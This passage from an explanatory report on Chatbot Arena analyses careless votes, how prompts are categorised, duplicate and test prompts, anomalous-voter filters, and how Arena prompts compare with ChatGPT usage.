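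Random votes should disturb the order less on today's text leaderboard, which has over nine million votes, but they would still shrink the gaps between models. If 10 percent of decisive votes were random, a true lead of 100 points would look like about 90, however many votes Arena collected. Careless votes that favour certain models would be worse, because they wouldn't average out. For example, someone who always picks the longer answer without reading it helps models that write at length. When Zhao and colleagues made the replaced votes favour one model instead, replacing 10 percent of votes raised each of the three models by four to nine places.

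Nobody knows what share of Arena's real votes are careless. Zhao and colleagues used 10 percent as a test value and write that they can't estimate the true figure. It can't be inferred from disagreement alone, because careful people also disagree. Zhao and colleagues gave four computer science students unlimited time to rate answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the students' agreement was between −0.12 and 0.27.

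Opposing votes on Arena are common too. Moondra and colleagues report that 72 percent of decisive votes in the 2025 release cancel out, meaning that each can be matched with a vote for the other model in the same pair. In other words, the more popular model in each pair won about 64 percent of the decisive votes on average. Closely matched models would produce much the same result even if everyone voted carefully.

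Zhao and colleagues suggest looking for careless voters by comparing each person's overall ranking of the models with other people's. Liu and colleagues developed a similar method that estimates how closely each voter follows the general ranking. When they altered some voters' choices in simulations, it identified those voters with about 90 percent accuracy. But it could mistake a careful person with unusual tastes for a careless one. It also needs many votes from each person, so Liu and colleagues used only the 42 addresses with at least 50 votes, leaving out more than 99 percent of the addresses in their data.

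## What topics do the prompts cover?

People ask Arena for things as varied as poems, holiday plans and C++ programs, but a large share of their prompts concern software. Estimates of that share for 2025 range from about 13 percent of English-language votes to about 30 percent of votes in all languages. The difference comes mostly from how researchers categorize the prompts.

Researchers sort the prompts with software because there are too many to read individually. Some use clustering, in which an algorithm groups similar prompts and a language model names each group. Others choose the categories in advance and have a language model check each prompt against them. Arena uses the second method to assign category tags such as "creative writing" and "hard prompt", and it ranks models separately within each category.

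### How clustering works

To cluster prompts, researchers first turn each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Prompts about similar things get similar numbers, so "plan three days in Rome" lies close to "what should I see in Lisbon?" and far from a request to fix a database query. An algorithm then groups prompts that lie close together. The groups have no names, so researchers give a language model a few examples from each one and ask for a label.

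Chiang and colleagues sorted Arena's early prompts by clustering their embeddings. Each embedding had 1,536 numbers, which they compressed to five because clustering works badly with so many dimensions. They then ran HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds regions where the prompts are densely packed, and required at least 32 prompts in each cluster. GPT-4 Turbo named each cluster from a sample of ten of its prompts.

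In *Arena Explorer*, Tang, Angelopoulos and Chiang grouped prompts into two levels of topics. They first clustered about 52,000 English prompts from June to August 2024, with duplicates removed, into narrow topics such as web development, Linux and shell scripting, business strategy, songwriting, and parody adventures set in the video game *Genshin Impact*. They then clustered the names and descriptions of these topics into broad categories. The three largest were Tech Programming, Creative Writing, and Puzzles & Math.

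The choice of embedding model can change these categories a good deal. Tang and colleagues compared two models on a sample of 10,000 prompts. One produced a large programming category that included questions about AI. The other put AI in a separate category and produced broad categories that were more even in size. Tang and colleagues write that the choice between the two results depends on human preference.

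The share of prompts that a clustering study assigns to programming depends on what the study counts as programming. For example, the Tech Programming category in *Arena Explorer* includes a topic called "GPU and CPU Performance and Comparison". Some of the people comparing graphics cards may have wanted one for video games and had no interest in programming.

### Why small clusters can hide a large field

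Chiang and colleagues concluded that the prompts were diverse. They found 600 clusters of prompts, the largest of which held only about 1 percent of the total. Most of the others held less than half a percent, and the clusters were not very similar to one another.

The prompts clearly do cover many subjects. But the size of the largest cluster is weak evidence about whether one field dominates, because clustering can split a field into dozens of pieces. Chiang and colleagues list these eight clusters in another part of their paper:

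| Cluster | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Poetry writing | 1.1% |
| Linguistic analysis and wordplay | 0.7% |
| Travel planning | 0.4% |
| C/C++ multi-threading | 0.3% |
| Python game programming | 0.2% |
| SQL database queries | 0.2% |
| Python basics | 0.2% |
| Film recommendations | 0.2% |

Four of the eight clusters are about programming. Together they hold 0.9 percent of the prompts, almost as many as the poetry cluster, which the algorithm happened not to split. If a fifth of all prompts were about programming, in clusters of 0.2 percent each, there would be 100 programming clusters, each much smaller than the poetry cluster. The low similarity between clusters doesn't rule this out, since a question about SQL has little in common with one about multi-threading.

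### A hierarchy of 400 topics

The 2025 data show both patterns. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorts all 135,634 votes in the April to July 2025 release into a three-level hierarchy.

They first had GPT-5 mini describe each prompt's subject and purpose in one English line of 12 to 20 words. They clustered these descriptions instead of the prompts themselves, so that prompts would be grouped by what they asked for rather than by shared wording. This also put prompts from more than 100 languages into English.

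Jung and colleagues then grouped the descriptions using k-means, a clustering method in which the researcher sets the number of groups. The algorithm places that many centre points among the embeddings, assigns each description to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The researchers tried between 100 and 600 groups and chose 400 as a compromise. More groups would have made the topics more specific but left fewer votes in each, making it harder to tell models apart within a topic.

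Finally, they asked GPT-5.2 to arrange the 400 topics into broader categories, and corrected the result by hand. They moved 13 percent of the topics and added 10 percent of the higher-level categories themselves. The finished hierarchy has 53 categories at the middle level and eight at the top:

- Software Development
- Data, AI & Machine Learning
- Infrastructure & DevOps (running servers, networks and cloud services)
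- STEM Concepts & Education
- Business & Professional Services
- Creative Content & Media
- Expert Analysis & Specialized Knowledge
- Everyday Life & Assistance

With 400 topics, the average topic has 0.25 percent of the votes, or about 340. Jung and colleagues found that developer and AI topics together made up about 30 percent of the dataset, as much as 120 average topics. The same data could have looked very diverse by the test that Chiang and colleagues used.

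Jung and colleagues take the 30 percent as a sign that software developers and AI practitioners are overrepresented among Arena's users. That is plausible, and it is consistent with Angelopoulos's statement that a quarter of users write software for a living. But his figure may also come from an analysis of prompts, in which case it would not be independent evidence.

The hierarchy's History & Geopolitics category contains only 2,895 prompts, about 2 percent of the total. Jung and colleagues used three language models to identify the prompts in this category on which reasonable people disagree for political or cultural reasons. They found 1,158, less than 1 percent of the dataset. Of these, 249 were about political or historical issues in China, 162 were about conflicts between other countries, and 88 were requests for a value judgement, such as which side is right in the conflict between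 Israel and the Palestinians. This count leaves out disputed questions in other categories, such as public policy.

### Arena's category tags

A clustering algorithm puts each prompt in one group, but Arena can attach several tags to a prompt or none. LMArena published these shares for the redesigned site, which opened on 27 May 2025. They cover the period up to 25 July and count only the first vote in each evaluation session.

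| Category tag | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Hard prompt | 37.33% |
| Coding | 25.78% |
| Instruction following | 21.01% |
| Multi-turn (more than one message from the user) | 17.76% |
| Long query | 13.46% |
| Creative writing | 11.65% |
| Mathematics | 6.94% |

The shares add up to 134 percent, so many prompts must carry more than one tag. Only coding, creative writing and mathematics are topics in the usual sense. The other tags describe how long, difficult or demanding a request is. A single short question about the causes of the First World War might get no tag, so the table leaves out much of what people ask.

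The "hard prompt" tag also seems to favor technical tasks. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) lists seven criteria for it: a specific request, knowledge of a particular field, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world use. A typical programming task meets most of them. A request for advice about a difficult conversation with a parent may meet few, although a good answer could be harder to write. The coding and hard prompt tags therefore probably overlap a great deal.

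The mathematics tag is broad. Jung and colleagues found it on 8,035 prompts in their data, but only 2,773 remained after they used GPT-5.2 to select questions with a definite, checkable answer. Those 2,773 make up about 2 percent of all the votes in the release.

### One topic for each battle

Caoui used a language model to assign each battle one topic from categories that OpenAI developed to study ChatGPT. His figures cover only battles in English, 57,675 from 2024 and 71,175 from 2025.

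| Topic | June to August 2024 | April to July 2025 | Both periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 33.1% | 40.5% | 36.9% |
| Writing | 23.3% | 14.1% | 18.6% |
| Practical guidance | 10.1% | 19.0% | 14.7% |
| Coding | 14.0% | 13.1% | 13.5% |
| Mathematics | 11.3% | 4.1% | 7.6% |
| Other and multimedia | 4.0% | 5.4% | 4.7% |
| Casual conversation | 4.3% | 3.9% | 4.1% |

Arena looks much less technical in these figures. Information seeking, which covers questions about people, events and products, is by far the largest category. In OpenAI's scheme, practical guidance includes tutoring, how-to advice and help coming up with ideas. The two categories together grew from 43 percent of English battles in 2024 to almost 60 percent in 2025, while writing and mathematics together fell from 35 to 18 percent.

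Caoui used the same method for both periods, so a new classifier can't explain the change. But the company could have selected the votes differently for the two releases. Long sessions also count several times in the 2025 release.

### Why estimates of coding differ

The available figures for coding and software use different definitions and count different votes:

| Source | Votes | What counts | Share |
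|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | All votes up to mid-2024 | Arena's coding category | 19% |
| Caoui | June to August 2024, English only | Coding is the main topic | 14.0% |
| Caoui | April to July 2025, English only | Coding is the main topic | 13.1% |
| LMArena | 27 May to 25 July 2025, first votes only | The conversation involves code | 25.8% |
| Jung and colleagues | April to July 2025 | The topic is software development or AI | About 30% |

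Language could explain some of the gap, though not plausibly all of it, because Caoui excluded everything that wasn't in English. English made up 52.5 percent of the votes in the 2025 release. If 13.1 percent of those votes concerned coding, the share in all other languages combined would have to be about 40 percent to reach LMArena's overall figure of 25.8 percent. Programmers outside the English-speaking world may use Arena more than other people there do, but a threefold difference would be surprising, especially since many of them write prompts in English.

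The definitions probably matter more. If someone pastes in a Python script and asks for a French translation of its comments, the conversation should get Arena's coding tag because it involves code, but Caoui's method could classify it as writing because its main purpose is translation. Arena's tag applies to the whole conversation, so it may also count cases where the user never mentions code but a model includes some in its answer.

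Jung and colleagues use an even wider definition. Their hierarchy has a category for choosing and comparing language models, along with others for servers and network connections. A question about which model is best at summarising contracts would fall under AI in their hierarchy, but would probably count as seeking information in Caoui's.

These figures are all valid, but they suit different purposes. Caoui's figure best indicates how many people came to Arena mainly for help with code, at least in English. LMArena's shows how often a model's handling of code could have influenced a vote. The 30 percent figure is closer to a measure of how much users' interests lean towards technology.

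### Whether coding has grown

LMArena reports a substantial increase in coding prompts after 17 April 2025. This is consistent with the rise from 19 percent in votes up to mid-2024 to 25.8 percent in summer 2025. In Caoui's data, however, coding fell from 14.0 to 13.1 percent. A difference that small could come from how the company selected the votes in each release, so it's safest to treat his coding share as flat.

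Both findings could be correct. Code may have appeared in more conversations even if no more of them were mainly about coding. Caoui found that answers in 2025 were about twice as long as in 2024, and longer answers have more room for sample code. Coding could also have grown among people writing in other languages, whom he left out.

Another difference is that the 19 percent covers everything since the site opened in 2023, while Caoui's first period begins in June 2024, so he would miss any earlier growth. Researchers could test some of these explanations with the 2025 release, which marks every conversation that involves code. If many of those conversations have another main topic, that would explain much of the gap between Caoui's share and LMArena's.

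### The change of classifier

LMArena also changed the language model that assigns most of its tags, from Llama 3 70B to a March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3. This makes trends in the tags harder to interpret. The company tested both models on a small set of prompts, counting a tag as correct if at least two of four larger language models agreed with it.

LMArena reports the precision and recall of each classifier. Precision is the share of the tags it assigns that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct tags that it finds. Together they show whether a classifier assigns a tag too often or too rarely:

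prompts tagged ÷ prompts that should have the tag = recall ÷ precision

For instruction following, Llama 3 had a recall of 0.886 and a precision of 0.566, so it tagged about 1.57 times as many prompts as it should have. DeepSeek V3 had a recall of 0.698 and a precision of 0.886, so it tagged about 0.79 times as many as it should have. Switching from Llama 3 to DeepSeek V3 would have roughly halved the category even if users had kept asking the same things.

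Combining these figures with the reported accuracy gives the approximate share of test prompts that each classifier tagged:

| Category tag | Reference labels | Llama 3 70B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 18% | 28% | 14% |
| Hard prompt | 41% | 26% | 31% |
| Mathematics | 11% | 13% | 12% |
| Creative writing | 11% | 11% | 11% |

LMArena says that the new classifier largely explains the drop in instruction following. It doesn't say the same about the increase in hard prompts, but in the test DeepSeek V3 tagged about a fifth more of the same prompts as hard, so some of that increase may also come from the classifier and not from users asking harder questions.

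The declines in creative writing and mathematics look more genuine. The two classifiers tagged almost equal shares of the test prompts in those categories, and Caoui found large declines in writing and mathematics using the same method throughout. His writing category covers more than creative writing, so the match is approximate. The test didn't cover the coding tag, which Arena stores separately, so it doesn't show whether the growth in coding has a similar cause.

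Even the newer classifier missed about 40 percent of the test prompts that the reference labels marked as hard. If it made the same errors on the site, about half of Arena's prompts in mid-2025 were hard by the reference standard, compared with the published 37 percent. The reference labels also come from language models, and they are fairly generous, because a two-two split among the four models counted as "hard".

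### Expert and occupational prompts

In November 2025 the company introduced leaderboards for expert-level questions and for prompts related to particular occupations. Arena's summary of the announcement describes problems "drawn from real work, across diverse disciplines". According to LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, the expert leaderboard uses only the hardest prompts from expert users. Arena's help pages describe these prompts as created by "expert contributors".

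Arena probably infers expertise from the prompts, because people can create an account with little more than an email address. These descriptions, however, make it sound as if the company knows who its experts are. A well-informed patient could be counted as a medical expert, while a doctor who asks for a recipe would not be. Likewise, the occupational categories can identify questions about law or medicine, but not whether a lawyer or doctor asked them.

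Local AI Master, an independent website, says the expert category contains the hardest 5.5 percent of prompts. The website is a secondary source, so the figure may not be accurate. If it is right, the expert category is about a seventh of the size of the "hard prompt" category in mid-2025.

Judging by the titles on its list of research posts, which runs to October 2026, Arena has not published a new breakdown of text prompts by topic since that launch. The mix has probably changed. The converted single-model chats that Arena began counting in May 2026 contain more coding than ordinary battles, which would raise the coding share. But Arena also has a separate leaderboard for web development, and in June 2026 it launched another for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks. Programmers who use those instead would leave fewer coding prompts on the text leaderboard.

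## How many prompts are greetings, repeats or tests?

About a quarter of the prompts typed into Arena each day in 2024 closely resembled one from an earlier day. Some were greetings such as "hi", and some were stock questions that people use to test models. But the most common repeat was probably one person asking several pairs of models the same question.

The main evidence comes from *How Many User Prompts are New?*, a study by Dunlap, Lu and colleagues that LMArena published in April 2025. They examined 355,575 battles from May to December 2024 to find out how many prompts were "fresh", because a steady supply of new questions makes it harder for developers to train their models on the test.

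### How the study looked for repeats

Dunlap and colleagues turned each prompt into an embedding, the list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how alike two embeddings were by their cosine similarity. This treats each list as an arrow and depends on the angle between the two arrows:

similarity of A and B = (A · B) / (length of A × length of B)

Here A · B means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Arrows that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and arrows at right angles have a similarity of 0. The study counted two prompts as duplicates if their similarity was at least 0.7.

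The researchers compared each prompt with all earlier prompts, then with only those at least a day older, and then with only those at least a week older. If someone asks the same riddle five times in one afternoon, the last four count as repeats in the first comparison, but all five can count as new in the other two.

About 75 percent of each day's prompts had no match on an earlier day. The share started at 100 percent, since there were no earlier prompts to match, and settled between 70 and 80 percent as the collection grew. Dunlap and colleagues expect it to stay in that range.

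The true share of fresh prompts was probably lower. The collection began in May 2024, so a question people had asked in 2023 could count as new. It also seems to contain only some of the battles from its period. LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024) gives 749,205 votes up to about the start of May 2024, and the battle log had reached about 1.8 million by mid-August. If the study included one battle in three, it would miss a prompt's only earlier copy two-thirds of the time.

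Dunlap and colleagues also compared the prompts with popular benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) and found matches for less than 1 percent of the prompts. Memorising benchmark answers therefore helps a model little on Arena, though developers might still gain from training on Arena's own prompts.

### Why the threshold matters

Dunlap and colleagues sensibly chose a threshold of 0.7 by reading pairs of prompts and judging when both made the same request, but no single threshold suits every prompt. At 0.7, requests for a poem about autumn and a poem about spring might count as duplicates, although a model could write one well and the other badly. At a much higher threshold, two wordings of the same riddle might count as different questions, which would raise the share of fresh prompts.

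Other definitions give very different answers. LMSYS counted prompts with similar spelling as duplicates and found that they made up 9 percent of about 7,300 prompts from spring 2024. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, a page about a dataset of 128,287 Arena battles, describes the prompts as "almost never reused across pairs" of models. That is hard to reconcile with the freshness study unless every new wording counts as a new prompt.

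*Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that 5.81 percent of 13,197 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, were exact duplicates. When prompts sharing about 90 percent of their three-word sequences also counted as duplicates, the figure for the same prompts was 31.32 percent.

### Does 65 percent mean new or repeated?

The freshness study gives conflicting figures for how many prompts were repeats when same-day matches count. Dunlap and colleagues first write that 65 percent of prompts had appeared before. A few sentences later, they write that removing repeats by the same user on the same day raises the share of unique prompts "from 65% to 80%", which implies that 35 percent were repeats before the removal.

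Their other figures help to show which is right. They report that most duplicates came from the same day, and that the same user had submitted 60 percent of these. Applying the 60 percent to all repeats gives a rough check:

| Out of 100 prompts | If 65 were unique | If 65 were repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Unique prompts | 65 | 35 |
| Repeats by the same user on the same day | 21 | 39 |
| Unique share after removing those repeats | 82% | 57% |

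The study's figure after removal is 80 percent, so 65 percent is almost certainly the share of unique prompts. About 35 percent of prompts, then, repeated an earlier one, and about a fifth of all prompts were same-day repeats by the same person.

### One person, several pairs of models

Someone who wants to compare many models can ask a question, vote, and start a new battle with the same question. If a person asks for the same limerick in five battles, they judge up to ten models on the same request. Differences between the votes then can't come from a harder question or a stricter voter. Dunlap and colleagues call the habit encouraging for this reason.

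But one person's limerick then counts five times in the ranking. Repeating a question may also make the battles less anonymous, because a person who sees the same joke again may remember which model wrote it. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* reports that an attacker can identify the model behind an answer with more than 95 percent accuracy. An ordinary visitor would surely do worse, but could recognise a distinctive answer without special tools.

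There is some evidence that repeat voters did not distort the results much in 2024. LMSYS recalculated the win rate of Meta's Llama 3 70B model, giving each voter equal weight however often they voted, and the rate rose only from 54.1 to 54.3 percent.

### Questions that people use as tests

The best-known test question is how many r's are in "strawberry". The answer is three, but many models used to get it wrong. Another is whether 9.11 or 9.8 is bigger. According to Dunlap and colleagues, people often ask such questions when a new model comes out.

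In the week of 8 August 2024, the share of fresh prompts fell sharply. OpenAI had just released an update to GPT-4o, and many of the most common prompts that week were versions of the strawberry question. This may help to explain why Chen, Zheng and Zhu found a jump in traffic and in "both are bad" votes from 7 August, since that is the obvious vote when both models miscount the letters.

Jung and colleagues found 205 versions of the strawberry question in the April to July 2025 release, or 0.15 percent of its 135,634 votes. A question that rare can hardly affect the ranking. If one model always answered it correctly, its rival never did, and the two were equal on everything else, the first model would lead by about half a rating point.

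The effect could be much larger for a new model, because tests come in waves. If the strawberry question made up 5 percent of the battles between those two models, the lead would be about 17 points. Arena also shows new models more often than most others, so a new model may get many of its early votes during a wave that older models missed.

One advantage of tester prompts is that the voter usually knows the right answer. But a developer can teach a model the answer to one famous spelling question without making it better at spelling, and that would also raise its ranking.

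Nobody has published a count of all the tests on Arena, and the figure of 205 covers just one of them. Many tests never become popular. LMSYS's example prompts include a riddle about ducks walking in a line and a request to explain entropy using only words that start with "a" or "t". Both look like tests, but a search for duplicates could easily count them as new prompts.

### Greetings

Dunlap and colleagues found that greetings made up 2.1 percent of the prompts in the freshness study, or about 7,500 battles. Jung and colleagues found over 1,000 in the 2025 release, which is at least 0.7 percent. Greetings may not have become less common, because the two groups counted them differently. Dunlap and colleagues counted variations of "hi" in various languages, while Jung and colleagues counted prompts that contained only a simple greeting. LMArena may also have selected the battles differently.

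Voters picked a winner in 79 percent of the greeting battles in 2025, compared with 72.5 percent of battles across the whole release, even though the two answers to a greeting often barely differed. Jung and colleagues suggest that these choices were arbitrary and add noise to the ranking.

Many of the votes on greetings were probably arbitrary, but some may reflect a preference about tone, since a greeting gives voters little else to judge. LMSYS found that Llama 3's answers were friendlier than its rivals' and used more exclamation marks, and that these traits were slightly more common in the battles it won. A preference for cheerful replies is real, even if it doesn't show how well the model can answer a question.

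If people voted arbitrarily on greetings, a 100-point lead would shrink by only about one point at the 2025 share of greetings. If every voter instead preferred the same model's greeting, that model would lead an otherwise equal rival by about 3 points at the 2025 share and about 7 at the 2024 share. First and second place were 7 points apart in November 2026, but real preferences would be much less one-sided.

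### How Arena removes duplicates

LMSYS introduced a rule in May 2024 to reduce the influence of greetings, which it said came largely from first-time users. It took the most common 0.1 percent of prompts, about 1,000 of them, and kept only 25 copies of each. If people had typed "hello" 5,000 times, only 25 of those battles would count toward the ranking.

The rule removed about 8.6 percent of all votes. It left 25 copies of each of the 1,000 prompts, or about 25,000 votes, when Arena had a little over a million prompts. The 1,000 prompts must therefore have accounted for roughly 11 percent of votes before the change. That share is far higher than the 2.1 percent that were greetings in the freshness study, perhaps because greetings were more common in the site's first year or because the set included other popular questions.

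The rule probably misses most other repeats. It appears to count copies of the same text, so it could miss the 205 versions of the strawberry question if no single wording appeared more than 25 times. It also keeps all the votes of a person who asks the same unusual question in twenty battles. This retains the benefit of comparing models on the same question, but also gives that question extra weight.

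Greetings have even less influence on the separate "hard prompt" ranking. "Hello" meets none of the seven criteria for that category, so the classifier should leave it out.

In September 2025, Arena also began filtering its text data to remove requests to make or edit images. A text model can't fulfil these requests, so votes on its answers to them are weak evidence of how well it does its usual work.

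Dunlap and colleagues confirm that the ranking still removed duplicate greetings in April 2025. Arena's evaluation policy, published a year later as *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), doesn't mention duplicates, so it is unclear whether the limit of 25 still applies.

### What removing duplicates did to Llama 3

Llama 3 70B rose quickly to the top group of Arena's English ranking after its release in April 2024. LMSYS checked whether repeated prompts had helped it by removing duplicates from its battles against five leading models. These are its shares of the decisive votes:

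| Rival | With duplicates | Without duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 51.28% | 51.58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.06% | 49.48% |
| GPT-4 0125 | 48.58% | 49.04% |
| GPT-4 1106 | 50.72% | 52.12% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 47.74% | 47.73% |

Llama 3's win rate changed most against GPT-4 1106, by 1.4 percentage points. That pair had only 349 decisive votes, so a change of this size means little. Against all five rivals combined, Llama 3 won 49.6 percent of decisive votes both before and after LMSYS removed about 630 of them.

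This is good evidence that voters did not favour Llama 3 on repeated prompts, but much weaker evidence that repeats are harmless in general. Llama 3's win rate was already close to 50 percent against all five rivals, so removing arbitrary votes could hardly have changed it. A match between a strong model and a weak one would have been a better test.

### The filter for anomalous users

Removing duplicate prompts does nothing about someone who votes carelessly on many different ones. The check that Chiang and colleagues developed looks instead at whether a person's votes are unusual. For each pair of models, it designates one model and calculates how surprising a vote for that model would be:

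p = (1 + earlier votes for that model) / (1 + all earlier votes on that pair)

A small p means that few earlier voters made the same choice. A vote for the other model gets a p of 1. The filter adds up −2 × ln(p) over all of a person's votes, so unusual votes raise the total and votes with a p of 1 add nothing. It compares the total with a limit at five random moments during the first 100 votes, which makes it hard to time bad behaviour around the checks.

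Suppose someone casts ten votes, each for a designated model that only 10 percent of earlier voters chose. Each vote adds about 4.6, for a total of 46. At the stricter of the two settings that Chiang and colleagues tried, the limit after ten votes is about 35, so a check at that point would flag this person. If 20 percent of earlier voters had made each of these choices, the total would be about 32 and the person would pass.

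Chiang and colleagues report that about 90 percent of the users the filter flagged really were anomalous. They call this the "true positive" rate, which makes the filter sound better than it is. It missed about half of the anomalous users in their test because those users behaved oddly only some of the time.

The filter is also nearly useless when two models are evenly matched, because either choice is common among earlier voters and so neither looks suspicious. A person who types "hi" a hundred times and votes at random on such pairs would reach a total of about 69, while the limit after 100 votes is over 240. A few careless votes could also change the leaderboard order of these pairs most easily.

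It is unclear how much Arena has relied on this method. In its May 2024 policy, LMSYS (2024) described identifying anomalous users as part of its evaluation process, and the study of manipulation lists "malicious user detection" among the defences Arena already had. But a 2025 version of the policy, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, still listed "statistical methods" among the defences LMArena planned to add. The April 2026 policy doesn't mention anomalous users.

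## How do Arena prompts compare with ordinary chatbot use?

In 2025, coding and mathematics were about three times as common in English battles on Arena as in messages to ChatGPT. But coding was probably more common on Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, than on Arena. Whether Arena has too many technical prompts therefore depends on which chatbot it is compared with.

### What "general users" can mean

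A study of general users can count people, conversations or messages, and the results can be very different. If one person sends a chatbot one message asking for a recipe and another sends it 99 messages about a database, half of the users want help with cooking, but only 1 percent of the messages are about food.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* counts active users and assigns each one the language they write in most often. Its *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* counts messages instead, and tracks the share sent by people aged 35 and over in 111 countries.

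The choice of product matters just as much. ChatGPT is the obvious starting point because by July 2025 it had 700 million weekly users, about a tenth of the world's adults, who sent 18 billion messages a week. But figures for ChatGPT's consumer plans leave out company accounts, other chatbots, programs that send requests to a model through a programming interface (API), and most work by AI agents.

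Arena's text battles are most like consumer chat, because a person types a message and reads the answer. Comparing Arena's prompts with those sent to ChatGPT is therefore a reasonable way to judge how typical they are of everyday chatbot use. The comparison is much less useful for a company choosing a model to run a coding agent.

### How OpenAI studied ChatGPT

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, is the most detailed account of everyday use. The researchers sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. The sample covers the free plan and the two paid plans for individuals. It excludes deleted conversations and people who used ChatGPT without logging in, said they were under 18, or had opted out of letting OpenAI train models on their messages.

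These exclusions probably remove some of the most private uses. Arena may also get fewer such prompts because its users have to accept that their conversations can become public.

Software removed personal details from the messages, and then GPT-5 mini assigned each message to one of 24 categories, such as translation or computer programming. The model also received up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation, because many messages make no sense alone. For example, "10 more" is unclear without the person's earlier request for activities to do with teenagers. The researchers, who did not read the messages themselves, then combined the 24 categories into seven broad topics.

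To check the classifier's topic labels, three people labelled 149 messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the classifier scored 0.56 against the most common human label, and the people scored 0.47 against one another. The classifier was therefore about as reliable as a person, though people often disagreed. The classifier chose technical help less often than they did, so the published share of technical help in ChatGPT use may be slightly too low.

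Chatterji and colleagues found that the share of ChatGPT messages related to paid work fell from 47 percent in June 2024 to 27 percent in June 2025. The number of work messages more than tripled over that period, from 213 million to 716 million a day, but other uses grew faster.

ChatGPT's users changed too. In the first few months after its release in November 2022, about 80 percent of active users whose first names suggested a gender had typically masculine names. By June 2025, that share had fallen to 48 percent. If 80 percent of Arena's voters are male, as some bloggers guess, their gender mix is much closer to that of ChatGPT's earliest users than to that of its users in 2025.

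ChatGPT's users are also young. Among adults who gave their age, those between 18 and 25 sent 46 percent of the messages. Use grew especially fast in countries where GDP per person is between $10,000 and $40,000. Arena publishes no comparable figures.

### Arena and ChatGPT side by side

Caoui sorted English battles on Arena into categories based on OpenAI's, so they can be roughly compared with ChatGPT use. The ChatGPT figures in this table come directly from the study by Chatterji and colleagues, except for the 5.1 percent, which comes from that study as cited by Caoui.

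| Topic | Arena, June to August 2024 | ChatGPT, July 2024 | Arena, April to July 2025 | ChatGPT, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 33.1% | 14% | 40.5% | 24% |
| Writing | 23.3% | 36% | 14.1% | 24% |
| Practical guidance | 10.1% | 29% | 19.0% | 29% |
| Coding and mathematics | 25.3% | 12% | 17.2% | 5.1% |

Information seeking, writing and practical guidance together made up 74 percent of English battles on Arena in 2025 and about 77 percent of ChatGPT messages. In that sense, most of what people ask on Arena is ordinary. But people on Arena ask for information more often than ChatGPT users do, and for writing or practical guidance less often.

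The largest relative difference is in coding and mathematics, whose share on Arena was 3.4 times as large as on ChatGPT in 2025. Coding accounted for most of the difference. Caoui puts ChatGPT's average shares for May 2024 to June 2025 at 4.6 percent for coding, including data analysis, and 3.0 percent for mathematics. Arena's shares in the 2025 release were 13.1 percent for coding and 4.1 percent for mathematics.

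Between 2024 and 2025, information seeking grew on both Arena and ChatGPT, while writing and technical requests shrank. Arena's topics could therefore have shifted because people everywhere were using chatbots differently, even if the same kinds of people kept coming to the site. However, the share of requests for practical guidance nearly doubled on Arena but stayed constant on ChatGPT.

The share of technical requests was higher on Arena than on ChatGPT by about 13 percentage points in 2024 and 12 in 2025. The ratio of Arena's share to ChatGPT's rose from about two to more than three because technical requests had become so rare on ChatGPT.

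Arena prompts are more technical than even work-related ChatGPT messages, of which just over 10 percent were for technical help in July 2025. The gap is therefore hard to explain by assuming that people use Arena for work and ChatGPT for everything else.

Programmers probably explain part of the difference. On ChatGPT, 57 percent of messages from people in computer-related jobs are for work, and 37 percent of those work messages ask for technical help, which is about 21 percent of all their messages. If a quarter of Arena's users behaved like them, in line with Angelopoulos's figure for software workers, and the rest behaved like the average ChatGPT user, technical prompts would make up roughly 10 percent of the total, well below the actual 17.2 percent.

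This estimate is rough, partly because the occupation figures cover only about 40,000 users whose jobs a data vendor could find in public sources. The remaining technical prompts could come from programmers who vote more than other people, from students, or from people who save their hardest problems for Arena.

ChatGPT users with typically masculine names are more likely than those with typically feminine names to ask for technical help and information, and less likely to ask for help with writing and practical guidance. Arena's prompts lean the same way, which fits the guess that its voters are mostly men. But this is weak evidence, since a crowd with many programmers of either sex could produce a similar pattern.

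### Why the topics don't match exactly

Caoui used OpenAI's headings but defined them differently, in ways that affect the comparison. OpenAI's classifier instructions list "Explain the causes of the French Revolution" as an example of tutoring, which belongs to practical guidance. Caoui's definition of information seeking includes explanations and historical background, so his classifier would probably put the same question there.

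Requests for tutoring or teaching make up 10.2 percent of ChatGPT messages, enough to change the picture. Here are ChatGPT's average shares for May 2024 to June 2025 before and after moving all of them to information seeking:

| Topic | ChatGPT, as published | ChatGPT, with tutoring moved | Arena, April to July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 21.3% | 31.5% | 40.5% |
| Practical guidance | 28.3% | 18.1% | 19.0% |

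Moving every tutoring request nearly closes the gap in practical guidance and cuts the gap in information seeking by about half. This probably moves too many requests, because Caoui's classifier might count some of them as guidance, coding or mathematics. But the result suggests that Arena's users want practical advice about as often as ChatGPT's users do, and that the published figures differ mainly because the categories are defined differently.

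Other requests would change categories in the opposite direction. For example, OpenAI classifies a request for a laptop recommendation as information seeking, while Caoui classifies it as practical guidance.

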